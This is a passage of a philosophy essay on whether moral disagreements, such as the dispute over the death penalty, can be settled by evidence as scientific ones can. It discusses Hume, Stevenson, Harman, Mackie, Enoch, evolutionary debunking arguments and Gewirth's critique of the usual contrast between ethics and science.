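# Whether value disagreements can be decided by evidence as technical disagreements can

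## What would it mean for evidence to decide a disagreement?

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether disputes about good and bad have answers the way disputes about the physical world do. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, observed that the same thing seems good to one person and bad to another, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with his remark. The question now belongs mostly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether anyone can know them to be true.

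Two doctors who disagree about whether a drug damages the liver can give it to one group of patients and a placebo to another, then compare the number of cases of liver damage. If they disagree about whether they may help a dying patient end her life, they have no similar trial that both would accept as settling the matter.

### Kinds of disagreement and levels of principle

A technical disagreement is a dispute about what is the case, or about what would happen if somebody did something. This includes disputes about means, as when two ministers both want fewer road deaths but differ over whether lower speed limits or better lighting would prevent more of them. A value disagreement is a dispute about what is good, right or worth pursuing, or about how much one good counts against another. The same ministers might agree on how many lives a lower limit would save and how many hours drivers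 would lose, but differ over whether the lives saved justify the lost time. Most public disputes are mixed disagreements, with a factual part and an evaluative part.

Separating the factual parts of a disagreement from the moral parts is hard because some words that look factual also express a moral judgement. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth (2019) points out in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that people who call something a person are usually already granting it moral standing. All sides in the abortion debate seem to accept that killing a person is seriously wrong, but when they disagree about whether a fetus is a person, they are still having the same moral dispute.

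Principles also come at different levels. An ultimate principle is one that no further principle in its field justifies. In utilitarian ethics, this is the greatest-happiness principle, which says that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In science, it is the rule that beliefs should be tested against observation. An intermediate principle is one that people accept because an ultimate principle, together with facts, supports it. For example, a utilitarian keeps promises because breaking them tends to make people unhappy, and a physicist accepts Boyle's law, that a gas at constant temperature takes up half the space under twice the pressure, because measurements support it. So two utilitarians who disagree about an intermediate rule may have a purely technical disagreement, while a disagreement between a utilitarian and someone who rejects the greatest-happiness principle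 may not be purely technical. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth based his criticism of the usual contrast between ethics and science on this difference of level.

Here, a disagreement is decidable if parties who reasoned well from all the relevant evidence and arguments would come to agree because the evidence and arguments support that answer. Agreement reached some other way doesn't count. If a chemical in the water supply made everyone think alike about abortion, the dispute would end, but evidence and arguments would not have decided it. The word has a narrower meaning in logic, where a problem is decidable if some mechanical procedure answers every instance of it correctly in a finite number of steps.

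### Answers, methods and agreement

People often confuse whether a question has a correct answer with whether any method could reach that answer and whether people have agreed on it. A question can have a correct answer that no method could reach, or one that a method could reach but people have not agreed on.

A question can have a correct answer that no available evidence reveals. Some exact number of people were in Rome when Julius Caesar died, but nobody counted them, and no surviving record or remains would let a historian recover the figure. Evidence can also settle a question without persuading everyone. Radioactive decay in meteorites and old rocks shows that the Earth is about four and a half billion years old, and any suitably equipped laboratory can check the methods. Many people still believe the Earth is a few thousand years old, but their disagreement casts no doubt on the dating.

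People can also agree on a wrong answer. Smyth says that support for slavery was close to universal across cultures before 1700, and almost everyone now thinks that view was wrong. The amount of agreement is therefore a poor guide both to whether an answer is right and to whether a right answer exists. Someone who argues that the question of abortion has no answer because people have never agreed about it needs a further premise that ties truth to agreement. The British philosopher David Wiggins supplied one: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." With that premise, the argument depends mostly on which circumstances are favourable and whether people have ever been in them.

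### The death penalty, taken apart

Suppose Ruth supports the death penalty for murder and Daniel opposes it. Their dispute has at least five parts, and data are much more relevant to some than to others.

| Part of the dispute | What data could settle | What data would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Whether executions prevent more murders than long imprisonment does | How far preventing a murder can justify an execution |
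| Error | How often courts condemn innocent people | How many such deaths, if any, a state may accept |
| Cost | What a capital case costs beside a life sentence | Whether money should count when a life is at stake |
| Desert | What the murderer did, intended and understood | Whether anyone deserves to die for it |
| The state's right to kill | What the law and the constitution permit | Whether a government may kill a prisoner whom it could safely hold |

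A question that evidence could settle may still be unsettled. In the death penalty debate, researchers have worked hardest on deterrence, and the US National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of their studies. Some studies found that executions save large numbers of lives, some that executions increase homicide, and some that they make no difference. The report judged the studies as a whole uninformative about which of these is true.

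Its reasons show why a plainly factual question can be hard to answer. The studies needed to compare execution with the penalty a murderer would otherwise face, often life without parole, but none accounted for the severity of those other penalties. A state whose politics favour executions may also impose longer prison terms, so a study could mistake the effect of the prison terms for an effect of the executions. Many studies also assumed that would-be murderers respond to the real risk of execution, which even specialists struggle to calculate: only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed. A more fundamental problem is that nobody can observe the homicide rate a state would have had under a different law.

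An earlier committee of the same body had doubted in 1978 that statistics could ever settle the matter. The 2012 committee was less pessimistic and recommended better data and more modest assumptions. Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, later estimated what would have happened in four states (Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania) if they had not suspended executions. The estimate for each state came from a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states chosen to track its earlier homicide rate. Homicides came out lower in all four after the suspension, but by amounts that chance could explain. This is evidence against a large deterrent effect in those states, but, as the National Research Council stressed, failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

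Even the way people pose the question of the error rate mixes fact and value. The committee listed, among the questions it had not studied, whether the risk of mistaken execution is "acceptably small". An investigator might find out how small the risk is, but what makes it acceptable is a separate question.

Now suppose all the research succeeds. Ruth and Daniel both accept that each execution prevents two murders, that one executed prisoner in a hundred is innocent, and that a capital case costs twice as much as a life sentence. (These figures are invented.) They therefore agree that a hundred executions prevent two hundred murders and kill one innocent prisoner.

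Ruth can argue, as the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) did in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, that if executions deter murder, the state faces a trade of lives against lives, and a serious commitment to the sanctity of life may require the death penalty. Sunstein and Vermeule don't think error and arbitrariness in executions defeat this argument, because murder kills innocent people more arbitrarily still. Their argument is conditional, so the later finding that nobody knows whether executions deter does not refute it. Daniel can reply that an execution is a deliberate killing by the state, and that a government is responsible for such a killing in a different way than for a murder it fails to prevent. He might add that he would accept executions if each one saved a thousand lives, in which case he and Ruth differ about how to weigh deliberate killing against lives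 saved, or he might hold that no number would be enough.

If the data had instead shown that executions deter nobody, and Ruth cared only about saving lives, she would have had to change her mind and the dispute would be over. But if she thought that murderers deserve to die, she would not have had to change her mind, since she never relied on deterrence.

How far evidence can settle such disagreements depends on which Ruth is more common. The philosopher Katia Vavova, whom Smyth quotes, used this example to suggest that many apparent moral disagreements are really empirical. On her account, people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about deterrence. Smyth doubts this, and polls mostly support his view. In *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, the law professor Samuel Gross (1998) reported a 1991 survey in which 50% of supporters gave "a life for a life" as a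 reason, 19% mentioned stopping the murderer from killing again, and 13% cited deterrence. The share of Americans who believed that executions deter fell from about 60% in 1990 to 45% in 1997, while support for the death penalty stayed above 70% up to 1996, the last year in his main series.

More recent figures fit this. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty Despite Concerns About Its Administration*, a survey from April 2021, 63% of US adults said the death penalty does not deter serious crime. In the same survey, 60% favoured it for murder, according to Corrections1's *Poll*, a news report on the results. At least 23% of adults, more than a third of all supporters, must therefore have favoured the death penalty without believing that it deters serious crime.

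Still, facts would change some people's minds. Zeisel and Gallup (1989), in *Death Penalty Sentiment in the United States*, estimated that about a third of supporters might give up their position if they became convinced that executions do not deter and if the alternative were life without parole. Some opponents are persuadable too. In the 2021 survey, a quarter of them called the death penalty morally justified for murder, according to KTVU's *More than half of Americans support the death penalty, survey finds*. That quarter presumably object to something like wrongful convictions or unequal treatment, so better evidence or better courts might win them over. However, polls record the reasons people give, which may not be their actual reasons.

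### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of why agreement on the numbers is not enough. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality start with claims about what is so and move without warning to claims about what people ought to do. He observed that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who introduces it must explain how it follows from claims that do not contain it.

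Ruth's argument from deterrence, which Smyth sets out in much this form, has two premises. The first is that a state ought to adopt practices that significantly deter violent crime. The second is that the death penalty significantly deters violent crime. It follows that the state ought to adopt the death penalty. Criminologists can study the second premise, but however good their work is, the conclusion does not follow without the first.

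Hume's point is only about inference, though people often take it for more. It leaves open whether the first premise is true and whether anyone could have good reason to believe it. Statements about rainfall don't follow from premises that never mention rain either, but that doesn't make the weather a matter of taste. Hume's point does rule out a case for an "ought" that consists only of findings like the criminologists'.

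### What remains when the facts are agreed

Philosophers describe what is left of Ruth and Daniel's dispute in different ways. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, Ruth and Daniel hold contradictory beliefs, at least one of which is false, just as if they were arguing about the age of the Earth. Relativists also think that moral claims can be true, but hold that their truth depends on the standards of a person or a group. If Ruth and Daniel share standards, they can contradict each other in the ordinary way. If they don't, both may be right, and the relativist has to explain why they still seem to disagree. Many relativists borrow the explanation from non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs that could be true or false. Non-cognitivists think Ruth and Daniel have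 clashing attitudes, such as desires that no single law could satisfy. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude.

All three camps can accept that some moral disputes end once the parties know the facts. They differ most over disputes that would persist even if everyone were fully informed, reasoned well and had no bias. Such disagreements are called radical, and by definition evidence cannot decide them. Many critics of realism claim that radical disagreement is common in ethics and rare in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists tend to agree that such cases would be the most troublesome for their view, but question the grounds for thinking that there are many.

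Ruth and Daniel have not yet passed that test. They agree about murders, errors and costs, but Ruth may never have asked whether her belief in desert fits with the rest of what she thinks about punishment, and Daniel may be unable to imagine what victims' families go through. The American philosopher David Brink lists prejudice, failures of imagination and a lack of systematic reflection among the ordinary causes of moral error. If he is right, two people can agree on every statistic and still have much to discuss before their disagreement counts as radical.

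## Why have many philosophers held that evidence cannot settle values?

Suppose Ruth and Daniel correct every failing on Brink's list. They examine their prejudices, meet victims' families and condemned prisoners, and think hard about punishment in general, but they still disagree about the death penalty. Many twentieth-century philosophers thought more evidence might never resolve such a disagreement. Charles Stevenson based this view on what a moral dispute is, Gilbert Harman on what an observation can be evidence of, and J. L. Mackie on how much moral codes vary.

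### Stevenson: shared beliefs and opposed attitudes

In a short 1948 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors argue over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something more than the other does and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone, as when two friends who plan to dine together want different restaurants.

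People can disagree about what others' attitudes are without disagreeing in attitude themselves. Two pollsters may differ over whether voters will favour a new tax, for example, while both dislike the tax. Stevenson needed this distinction because earlier philosophers had defined "good" as something like "approved by most people", which would mean that a survey could establish what is good. He objected that a person can see that the majority approves of something without becoming any more inclined to favour it. On his own account, moral words serve mainly to change attitudes rather than to describe them.

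Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. A union says it is only right for the workers to earn more, and the company says they ought not to. The two sides may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits, but Stevenson thinks their clash of attitudes determines which facts matter and when the argument is over. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. Once the company favours the rise, the union stops arguing, even if they still disagree about living costs. If they agree on every fact raised and the company still opposes the rise, neither side will think they have settled anything.

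His argument then runs as follows:

1. A dispute about values ends only when the parties' attitudes stop clashing.
2. Scientific methods act directly only on beliefs, and they change attitudes only where a change of belief causes a change of attitude.
3. Nothing guarantees that people who share all their beliefs will share their attitudes.
4. So nothing guarantees that scientific methods can end a dispute about values.

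On this view, science can still do a great deal, because beliefs often change attitudes. A child who learns that a live coal burns no longer wants to touch it. But two people who share every belief, reason without error and overlook no evidence might still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. Stevenson claims only that this is logically possible and declines to say how likely it is. He sees no good grounds for believing that shared beliefs will always produce shared attitudes, but he thinks the assumption is useful because people who make it keep looking for differences in their beliefs.

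The best reply to Stevenson is that if moral judgements are beliefs, as realists think, people who share "all their beliefs" also share their moral beliefs and have no moral disagreement left. His two people can differ morally only if moral judgements are not beliefs or if "all" means "all non-moral". In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), the philosopher David Enoch raises this problem for anyone who calls a moral disagreement faultless because it would survive the correction of every false non-moral belief. He points out that a scientific disagreement might also survive the correction of every non-scientific mistake, and nobody would take that as a reason to doubt that science has right answers.

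Enoch imagines Joan and John, both sober and careful, doing the same long calculation and getting different results. An onlooker who already believes that the calculation has only one right result will conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, even without finding it. A realist can say the same of Ruth and Daniel. This defends realism but gives no one else a reason to adopt it, and Enoch concedes that, for someone with no prior view, a moral disagreement in which neither side seems at fault is some evidence against realism. Joan and John can also usually find the mistake by checking each other's working, while it is much less clear what Ruth and Daniel could check.

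Stevenson's account also fails to distinguish ending a dispute from deciding it. Suppose the union's negotiator finds out about the chairman's gambling debts and threatens to reveal them, and the company comes to favour the rise. A belief about the debts has changed the company's attitude, so by Stevenson's test the debts were relevant to whether the workers ought to earn more. But they are no reason to think that the workers deserve it. If some facts support a moral conclusion and others merely push people towards it, a theory of moral argument has to explain the difference, and a record of which facts changed people's attitudes can't do that.

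### Harman: the proton and the burning cat

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asked whether people can test moral principles the way scientists test theirs. In one sense they can, and his argument for this doesn't depend on Stevenson's theory of moral language. Suppose the principle is that anyone who must choose between five people living and one person living should always choose the five. A doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. But the principle also implies that a surgeon should cut up a healthy man if his organs would save five dying patients. Harman takes it as obvious that the surgeon must not, so the principle fails the test.

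Thought experiments test a moral principle against people's feelings about imagined cases. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also run real ones. Harman therefore asked what would count as observing that something is wrong. In his example, someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. They see it as wrong only because of moral views they already hold, but this still counts as observation, because all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Even seeing that a cat is burning requires knowing something about cats and fire.

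For Harman, the difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist watching a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails, sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman's argument compares the physicist with the passer-by who sees the cat:

1. Someone's observation is evidence for a theory only if the facts the theory describes help to explain why that person made it.
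2. The proton helps to explain why the physicist thought that a proton had gone by.
3. The wrongness of burning the cat does not seem to help to explain why the passer-by thought it wrong.
4. So the passer-by's thought does not seem to be evidence for any moral principle.

If the physicist's training would have produced the same thought with no proton there, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the passer-by's thought that burning the cat was wrong, we need the children, the petrol, the flames and a moral sensibility that may have come from the passer-by's upbringing. Saying that the act really was wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat because it was wrong, but replies that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true.

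Harman contrasts morality with mathematics. Nobody can see the number twelve, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. He finds no similar role for purely moral assumptions.

The American philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. His test, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quote, is to ask what would have happened if the moral claim had been false. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same without it. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that moral facts exist and looks for some that pass this test. For example, if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of millions of people, so his depravity seems to be part of the explanation for the order.

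The same test applies to the cat. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon holds that burning the cat is wrong because it is gratuitous cruelty. So to imagine the children doing nothing wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then the passer-by would not think it wrong. Harman's argument seems to require that the passer-by would have thought the act wrong even if it wasn't, and he has not shown this.

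But this test is too easy to pass. Suppose a sailor believes that whistling on board is unlucky, and that the whistling itself is what makes such an act unlucky. He hears a shipmate whistle and thinks, "That's unlucky." On his theory, if the act had not been unlucky, the shipmate would not have been whistling, and the sailor would not have had the thought. Bad luck therefore passes the test, although it does not exist. The test shows what follows if we already accept the sailor's theory of luck or Sturgeon's view of cruelty. Sturgeon can fairly answer that a physicist also relies on a great deal of accepted physics when she explains a vapour trail by a proton. His reply shows that people who already hold some moral views can consistently use them in explanations, but a sceptic could accept this and still doubt that anything is morally wrong. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveys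 the limits of the test and offers a different argument that moral properties are indispensable to explanation.

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. He thought we can have evidence even for claims that do not help to explain what we observe. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we can still have evidence for them, because facts about the average depend entirely on facts about individuals. If wrongness similarly consists in ordinary facts about harm or cruelty, evidence about those facts is evidence about wrongness. But it is difficult to establish which ordinary facts wrongness consists in, and Ruth and Daniel could not find out by watching any number of executions.

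Enoch gives a different reply to Harman. He thinks we should believe in moral truths mainly because nobody can sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that some exist, and that this reason is as good as needing them in explanations. If he is right, belief in moral truths doesn't need the kind of support that vapour trails give to belief in protons. But we might need to believe that our choices have right answers without knowing what those answers are, so his argument doesn't help Ruth and Daniel decide which of them is right.

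### Mackie: moral codes and ways of life

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued from the variety of moral codes. He knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too, but he thought the causes were different. Scientific disagreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, comes from "speculative inferences or explanatory hypotheses based on inadequate evidence", while he thought moral disagreement comes from people living differently. He found it more plausible that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that they live monogamously because they first saw that it was right. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, adds that moral disagreements are often unusually hard to resolve, and takes this as part of what he wanted to explain.

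On a common reading, his argument has this form:

1. Moral codes differ widely between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that moral codes reflect ways of life, rather than that people perceive objective values and most of them perceive them badly.
3. So there are no objective values.

As it stands, this conclusion doesn't follow. A monogamous life could cause people to approve of monogamy whether or not it is objectively better than the alternatives. Similarly, the Earth has an age even though most people get their beliefs about that age from a school or a church.

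The argument from variety to the absence of objective values needs Wiggins's premise, or a similar one, that if there were moral facts, people in favourable circumstances could discover them. Disagreement among such people would then count against moral facts. Realists could reject the premise and say that moral facts exist but are hidden from us, but few want to, because moral facts that nobody can discover would be useless for deciding how to live. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau says such a view would have "about zero appeal".

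Realists usually accept a weaker premise, that people can discover some moral facts in favourable conditions. This is compatible with a great deal of disagreement, because most people have never been in such conditions. Mackie's argument needs a premise that predicts widespread agreement, and realists have no obvious reason to grant him one. His account could still weaken their position indirectly. Some realists argue that when people come to agree on an issue, as they have on slavery, this is a sign that moral inquiry is discovering something. If changes in how people live explain the agreement as well as the disagreement, the agreement no longer supports realism.

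Enoch goes through Mackie's argument and several others like it. He first asks whether disagreement needs a special explanation, since people reason badly about most things and agreement may be what should surprise us. He accepts that some moral disputes are really about facts, but finds it very hard to believe that they all are. A Nazi who learned more about the physiology of pain would not come to support human rights as a result. That leaves some moral disagreement to explain, and Enoch thinks realists can explain much of it without giving up moral facts.

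The explanation Enoch stresses most is self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, nearly everyone who hears the argument must either give up most of what they own or accept that they are behaving terribly, so it would be no surprise if nearly everyone rejected it. Enoch thinks self-interest also explains why mathematicians disagree less, since few people stand to lose anything if a theorem is true. People disagree more about factual questions when they have something at stake, as creationists do in biology and social classes do in economics. He adds that it would have been much stranger if the American South had thought slavery wrong while the North defended it.

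This explanation fits the disputes over slavery and famine relief well, but Ruth and Daniel have no obvious stake in the death penalty, since neither expects to be executed. It also doesn't explain why philosophers who have spent years studying each other's arguments still disagree about what makes an act right. Enoch lists other causes much like Brink's, but admits that his explanations are only sketches, which psychologists and historians would have to fill in. He also points out that which explanation seems best depends partly on whether someone already has good reason to believe in moral facts. Mackie's argument can therefore add to a case against realism, but it has limited force on its own.

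Enoch separately considers the objection that ethics has no method for settling disputes. Two physicists who disagree about a theory can often agree on an experiment that would decide between them, but Ruth and Daniel cannot. Enoch replies that people who disagree morally do have methods, such as drawing analogies, looking for inconsistencies and trying to imagine what it is like to be on the other side. If the critic means that none of these methods is justified, Enoch replies that this claim needs its own argument. If the critic means that none is guaranteed to convince everyone, Enoch agrees but thinks this proves little, since a person can be too stubborn or self-interested to accept a good argument. If the critic means that people do not agree on which method to use, Enoch answers that this is one more disagreement, and the critic still has to show why disagreement counts against moral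 facts.

Enoch concludes that moral disagreement itself has "almost no weight" against realism. He also warns that arguments from disagreement may undermine themselves, because philosophers disagree about them as stubbornly as other people disagree about abortion. He thinks the most serious problem for his own view is explaining how anyone's moral beliefs could match moral facts that exist independently of what anyone thinks. Realists would face this problem even if everyone agreed, since we could still ask why the shared opinion should be correct.

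### Evidence against a reason

Evolutionary debunking arguments raise that problem by appealing to the origins of people's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any reason to trust the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether it was true or not. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does in fact grow wild in north-western Australia. Philosophers call a discovery like this an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without being evidence for the opposite.

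The argument about values has the same structure:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped people's values.
2. Natural selection does not favour values for being correct.
3. So people's values are unjustified, unless they have some other support.

Joyce argues that people have an innate moral capacity because it helped their ancestors cooperate. This would explain why people make moral judgements even if none were true. The American philosopher Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone leave more descendants, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to those truths. Street concludes that moral truths depend on people's own attitudes, but a sceptic could use much the same argument to conclude that nobody knows any moral truths.

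Other debunking arguments target particular values. Dale and Saad cite the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's attempt to debunk beliefs about retribution, which bears directly on Ruth's view. Suppose biologists showed that people feel that murderers deserve to suffer only because groups whose members punished killers did better than other groups. The feeling would then have spread whether or not anyone deserves to suffer. If Ruth believes in desert only because it seems obvious to her, she would lose her reason for believing in it, even though deterrence research could not undermine it. But this would not prove Daniel right, because murderers might still deserve to die and Ruth might have another argument for thinking so. Biologists could also investigate the origins of his own horror of deliberate killing.

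The biology is not enough by itself. Ruth also has to accept that she should not trust a belief if its source would have produced it whether or not it was true. That is a principle about when beliefs are justified, and no fossil or experiment establishes it.

Some philosophers, among them Guy Kahane and Selim Berker, object that debunking arguments would undermine other beliefs as well as moral ones, because natural selection also shaped the brains people use for arithmetic, physics and philosophy. Debunkers can reply that selection would have favoured accurate beliefs about things such as where the lions were, because those beliefs helped people to survive. But it is hard to see how true beliefs about protons, or about when a belief is justified, could have helped anyone to survive, and the debunking argument itself relies on a belief about justification. Debunkers might say that people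 reached these beliefs by reasoning carefully from their evolved starting points and correcting many mistakes on the way. They would then have to explain why people cannot correct their moral beliefs in the same way.

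## Does the usual contrast between ethics and science compare like with like?

Stevenson, Harman and Mackie all compared ethics with science, and each found a difference that seemed to count against ethics. Sneddon (2009) sets out a common version of the contrast. Scientists from very different cultures can typically agree on how good an explanation is, and the best account of their success is that they are discovering what the world is like. People who argue about ethics keep disagreeing about fundamentals, so we seem to have no similar reason to think that they are discovering anything.

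Alan Gewirth attacked this kind of contrast in *Positive "Ethics" and Normative "Science"* (1960). He taught philosophy at the University of Chicago when many philosophers were emotivists, or non-cognitivists of Stevenson's kind. Emotivists held that moral pronouncements resemble the claims in advertisements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

Gewirth summarizes his charge in the article's title, and he returns to the same problem in his 1972 lecture *Moral Rationality*. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the title and the lecture, which supplies much of the reasoning about ethics. The article itself may order or qualify the steps differently.

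### Two mismatches

Philosophers usually call science positive, because scientists describe the world, and ethics normative, because moralists tell people what to do. Some thought science could not be normative, or ethics positive. Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, called a normative science an "illogical concept" that mixes description with advocacy.

Gewirth swapped the adjectives because he was describing how people use the words "ethics" and "science". In his sense, positive ethics is whatever views people hold and call ethics, and normative science is only the inquiry that meets a standard of correctness. People who draw the usual contrast compare positive ethics with normative science.

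People who contrast ethics with science include every code that anyone has lived by when they count disagreements in ethics. In the lecture, Gewirth himself counts the doctrines of Aristotle, Nietzsche and Hitler as moralities, even though each restricts whose good matters, because the people who held them regarded them as supremely authoritative guides to life. But nobody counts the quarrel between astronomers and astrologers as a disagreement in science. Astrologers also make claims about nature, but their bad methods disqualify them as scientists.

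The usual contrast also compares principles at different levels. The moral disagreements people cite are often about ultimate principles, such as whether everyone's happiness matters equally, while the scientific agreements they cite are about intermediate principles, such as Boyle's law. Scientists also argue about theories, but Gewirth observed in *Subjectivism and Objectivism in the Social Sciences* that natural scientists all use broadly the same method when they do.

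The first mismatch helps produce the second. If we count people as scientists only when they test beliefs against observation, then scientists cannot disagree about whether to do so. We could create the same agreement in ethics by deciding that only utilitarians have ethical views. Everyone with ethical views would then accept the greatest-happiness principle and argue only about what makes people happy.

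Some philosophers came close to doing this. Kurt Baier held that moral rules "must be for the good of everyone alike", and called the outlook that includes this requirement the moral point of view. Gewirth replies that this describes one morality among many, and that calling it morality does not justify it over the others.

### A painkiller, an oracle and a dying patient

A fair comparison would keep the levels apart:

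| | Ethics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate principles** | Two utilitarians disagree about whether doctors should always tell patients that they are dying. Studies of how patients fare could settle it. | Two doctors disagree about whether a painkiller damages the liver. A trial could settle it. |
| **Ultimate principles** | A utilitarian disagrees with someone who thinks patients have a right to the truth whatever its effects. No study of the effects could settle it. | A doctor disagrees with someone who trusts an oracle over any trial. No trial could settle it in the same way. |

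Suppose the two doctors run a trial with a thousand patients in each group. After a year, forty patients on the drug and ten on the placebo have liver damage. The doctor who thought the drug was safe may change her mind or ask for a larger trial, but both doctors know what sort of result would prove her wrong.

The utilitarians are in much the same position. One thinks that bad news makes a patient's last months miserable, and the other thinks that suspicion is worse. They can compare hospitals with different policies and ask patients and families how they are coping. Misery is harder to measure than liver damage, but they agree on what to measure and why it matters.

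In 1937, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a real oracle used by the Azande of central Africa. They gave poison to a chicken while asking the oracle a question, and took the answer from whether the chicken lived or died. If two consultations conflicted, the Azande might conclude that someone had broken a taboo or that witchcraft had interfered.

Suppose a believer in such an oracle asks it whether the painkiller is safe, and the chicken survives, which means yes. The doctor shows him her trial results, and he replies that witchcraft damaged the forty livers. She says that trials have a better record than oracles, but when he asks how she knows, she can only point to more observations. He can reply that the oracle has confirmed its own reliability. Neither will persuade the other this way, because each can defend a method only by using it.

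The remaining disagreement, between the utilitarian and the person who believes patients have a right to the truth, follows much the same pattern. If a study finds that honest doctors leave their patients more distressed, the utilitarian will think this counts heavily against honesty. The person who believes in the right will regret the distress but still think the patients have a right to know.

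Gewirth points out that even the emotivists agreed about the upper row. A. J. Ayer, one of the best known, accepted that people who share moral principles can use facts to argue about a particular case, but denied that anyone can argue about whether the principles are valid. Gewirth thought the emotivists' opponents had made little progress on this point, because they too showed only that judgements follow once someone accepts a moral principle.

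The usual contrast compares the scientific cell in the upper row with the ethical cell in the lower row. Within each row, the two fields look much more alike. Some moral differences between societies may also belong in the upper row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of societies that differ over polygamy but may share more basic principles, which lead to different practices under different conditions. Mackie noticed this possibility but thought it mattered little.

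### What justifies trusting a trial?

The doctor can't prove her ultimate principle by running trials, and it is hard to see how else she could prove it. When she uses a trial to predict what a drug will do, she assumes that patients who have not yet taken it will respond like those who have. This is induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and Hume asked what could justify it. Logic doesn't, because the next thousand patients could respond quite differently without any contradiction. Experience doesn't seem to justify it either, because arguing that induction will go on working since it has worked so far is itself an induction.

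The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought it was confused to ask whether induction is reasonable. On his view, being reasonable means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence in the way induction requires, so the question is like asking whether the law is legal. But Gewirth's reply to Baier also applies here. The believer in the oracle can accept that doctors are "reasonable" in this sense and still ask why he should want to be reasonable.

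The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction as a bet. He accepted that there may be no method of prediction that works. But if the oracle, or anything else, reliably gave true answers, people who kept a record would notice and could start using it. So anyone who wants to make predictions has nothing to lose by using induction. A well-known difficulty is that countless other rules would do equally well in the long run but lead to different predictions today, and Reichenbach's argument gives the doctor no way to choose among them for her next patient.

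Gewirth considers induction rational because it starts from sense perception, which people can't alter to suit their wishes. He deliberately sets aside Descartes's and Leibniz's doubts about this. Gewirth is right that looking differs from wishful thinking, but this doesn't answer Hume's doubt about induction, because what people couldn't help seeing in the last thousand patients doesn't guarantee what they will see in the next thousand.

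Steigleder (1992), in *Die Begründung der normativen Ethik*, describes a more general difficulty with deriving an ultimate principle from something else. Each premise needs support from another, and the series either never ends, returns to its start, or stops at a premise that somebody simply asserts. The rule that beliefs should be tested against observation faces this problem as much as the greatest-happiness principle does.

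### What follows if Gewirth is right

Gewirth's argument removes one reason for thinking that ethics is worse off than science, but it doesn't show that the two are equal, because a fair comparison might still find a difference. Similarly, comparing a summer's day in Oslo with a winter's day in Rome gives no good reason to conclude that Oslo is warmer, but pointing out that mistake doesn't show that the two cities are equally warm.

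Even if the two fields are equal, we could draw opposite conclusions. A defender of ethics can say that people may rely on a moral principle without first proving it, since doctors may rely on trials without first solving Hume's problem. A sceptic can say that nobody has justified either practice. The defender's conclusion is more attractive because most people find it absurd to doubt that trials are a better guide than chickens.

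But the defender's argument allows too much. If people may rely on any moral principle without proof, the aristocrat may rely on his belief that only a few superior people matter, and the believer in the oracle may keep poisoning chickens to consult it. Ruth and Daniel would each be entitled to their view of the death penalty but no closer to finding out who was right. Gewirth was not satisfied with this, and later tried to prove that anyone who acts at all must accept that everyone has rights to freedom and well-being.

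Steigleder adds that a missing proof matters more in ethics. Scientists can manage without one because experience can still refute their theories, as long as they treat the surviving theories as conjectures. If nothing comparable can refute a moral principle, people without a proof would have to give up any claim to moral knowledge. They could still check their moral views for consistency, but a cruel moral code can be consistent. So even if both fields rest on unproved principles, it may matter that only scientists can learn from experience that they are wrong.

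### Prediction and what opponents want

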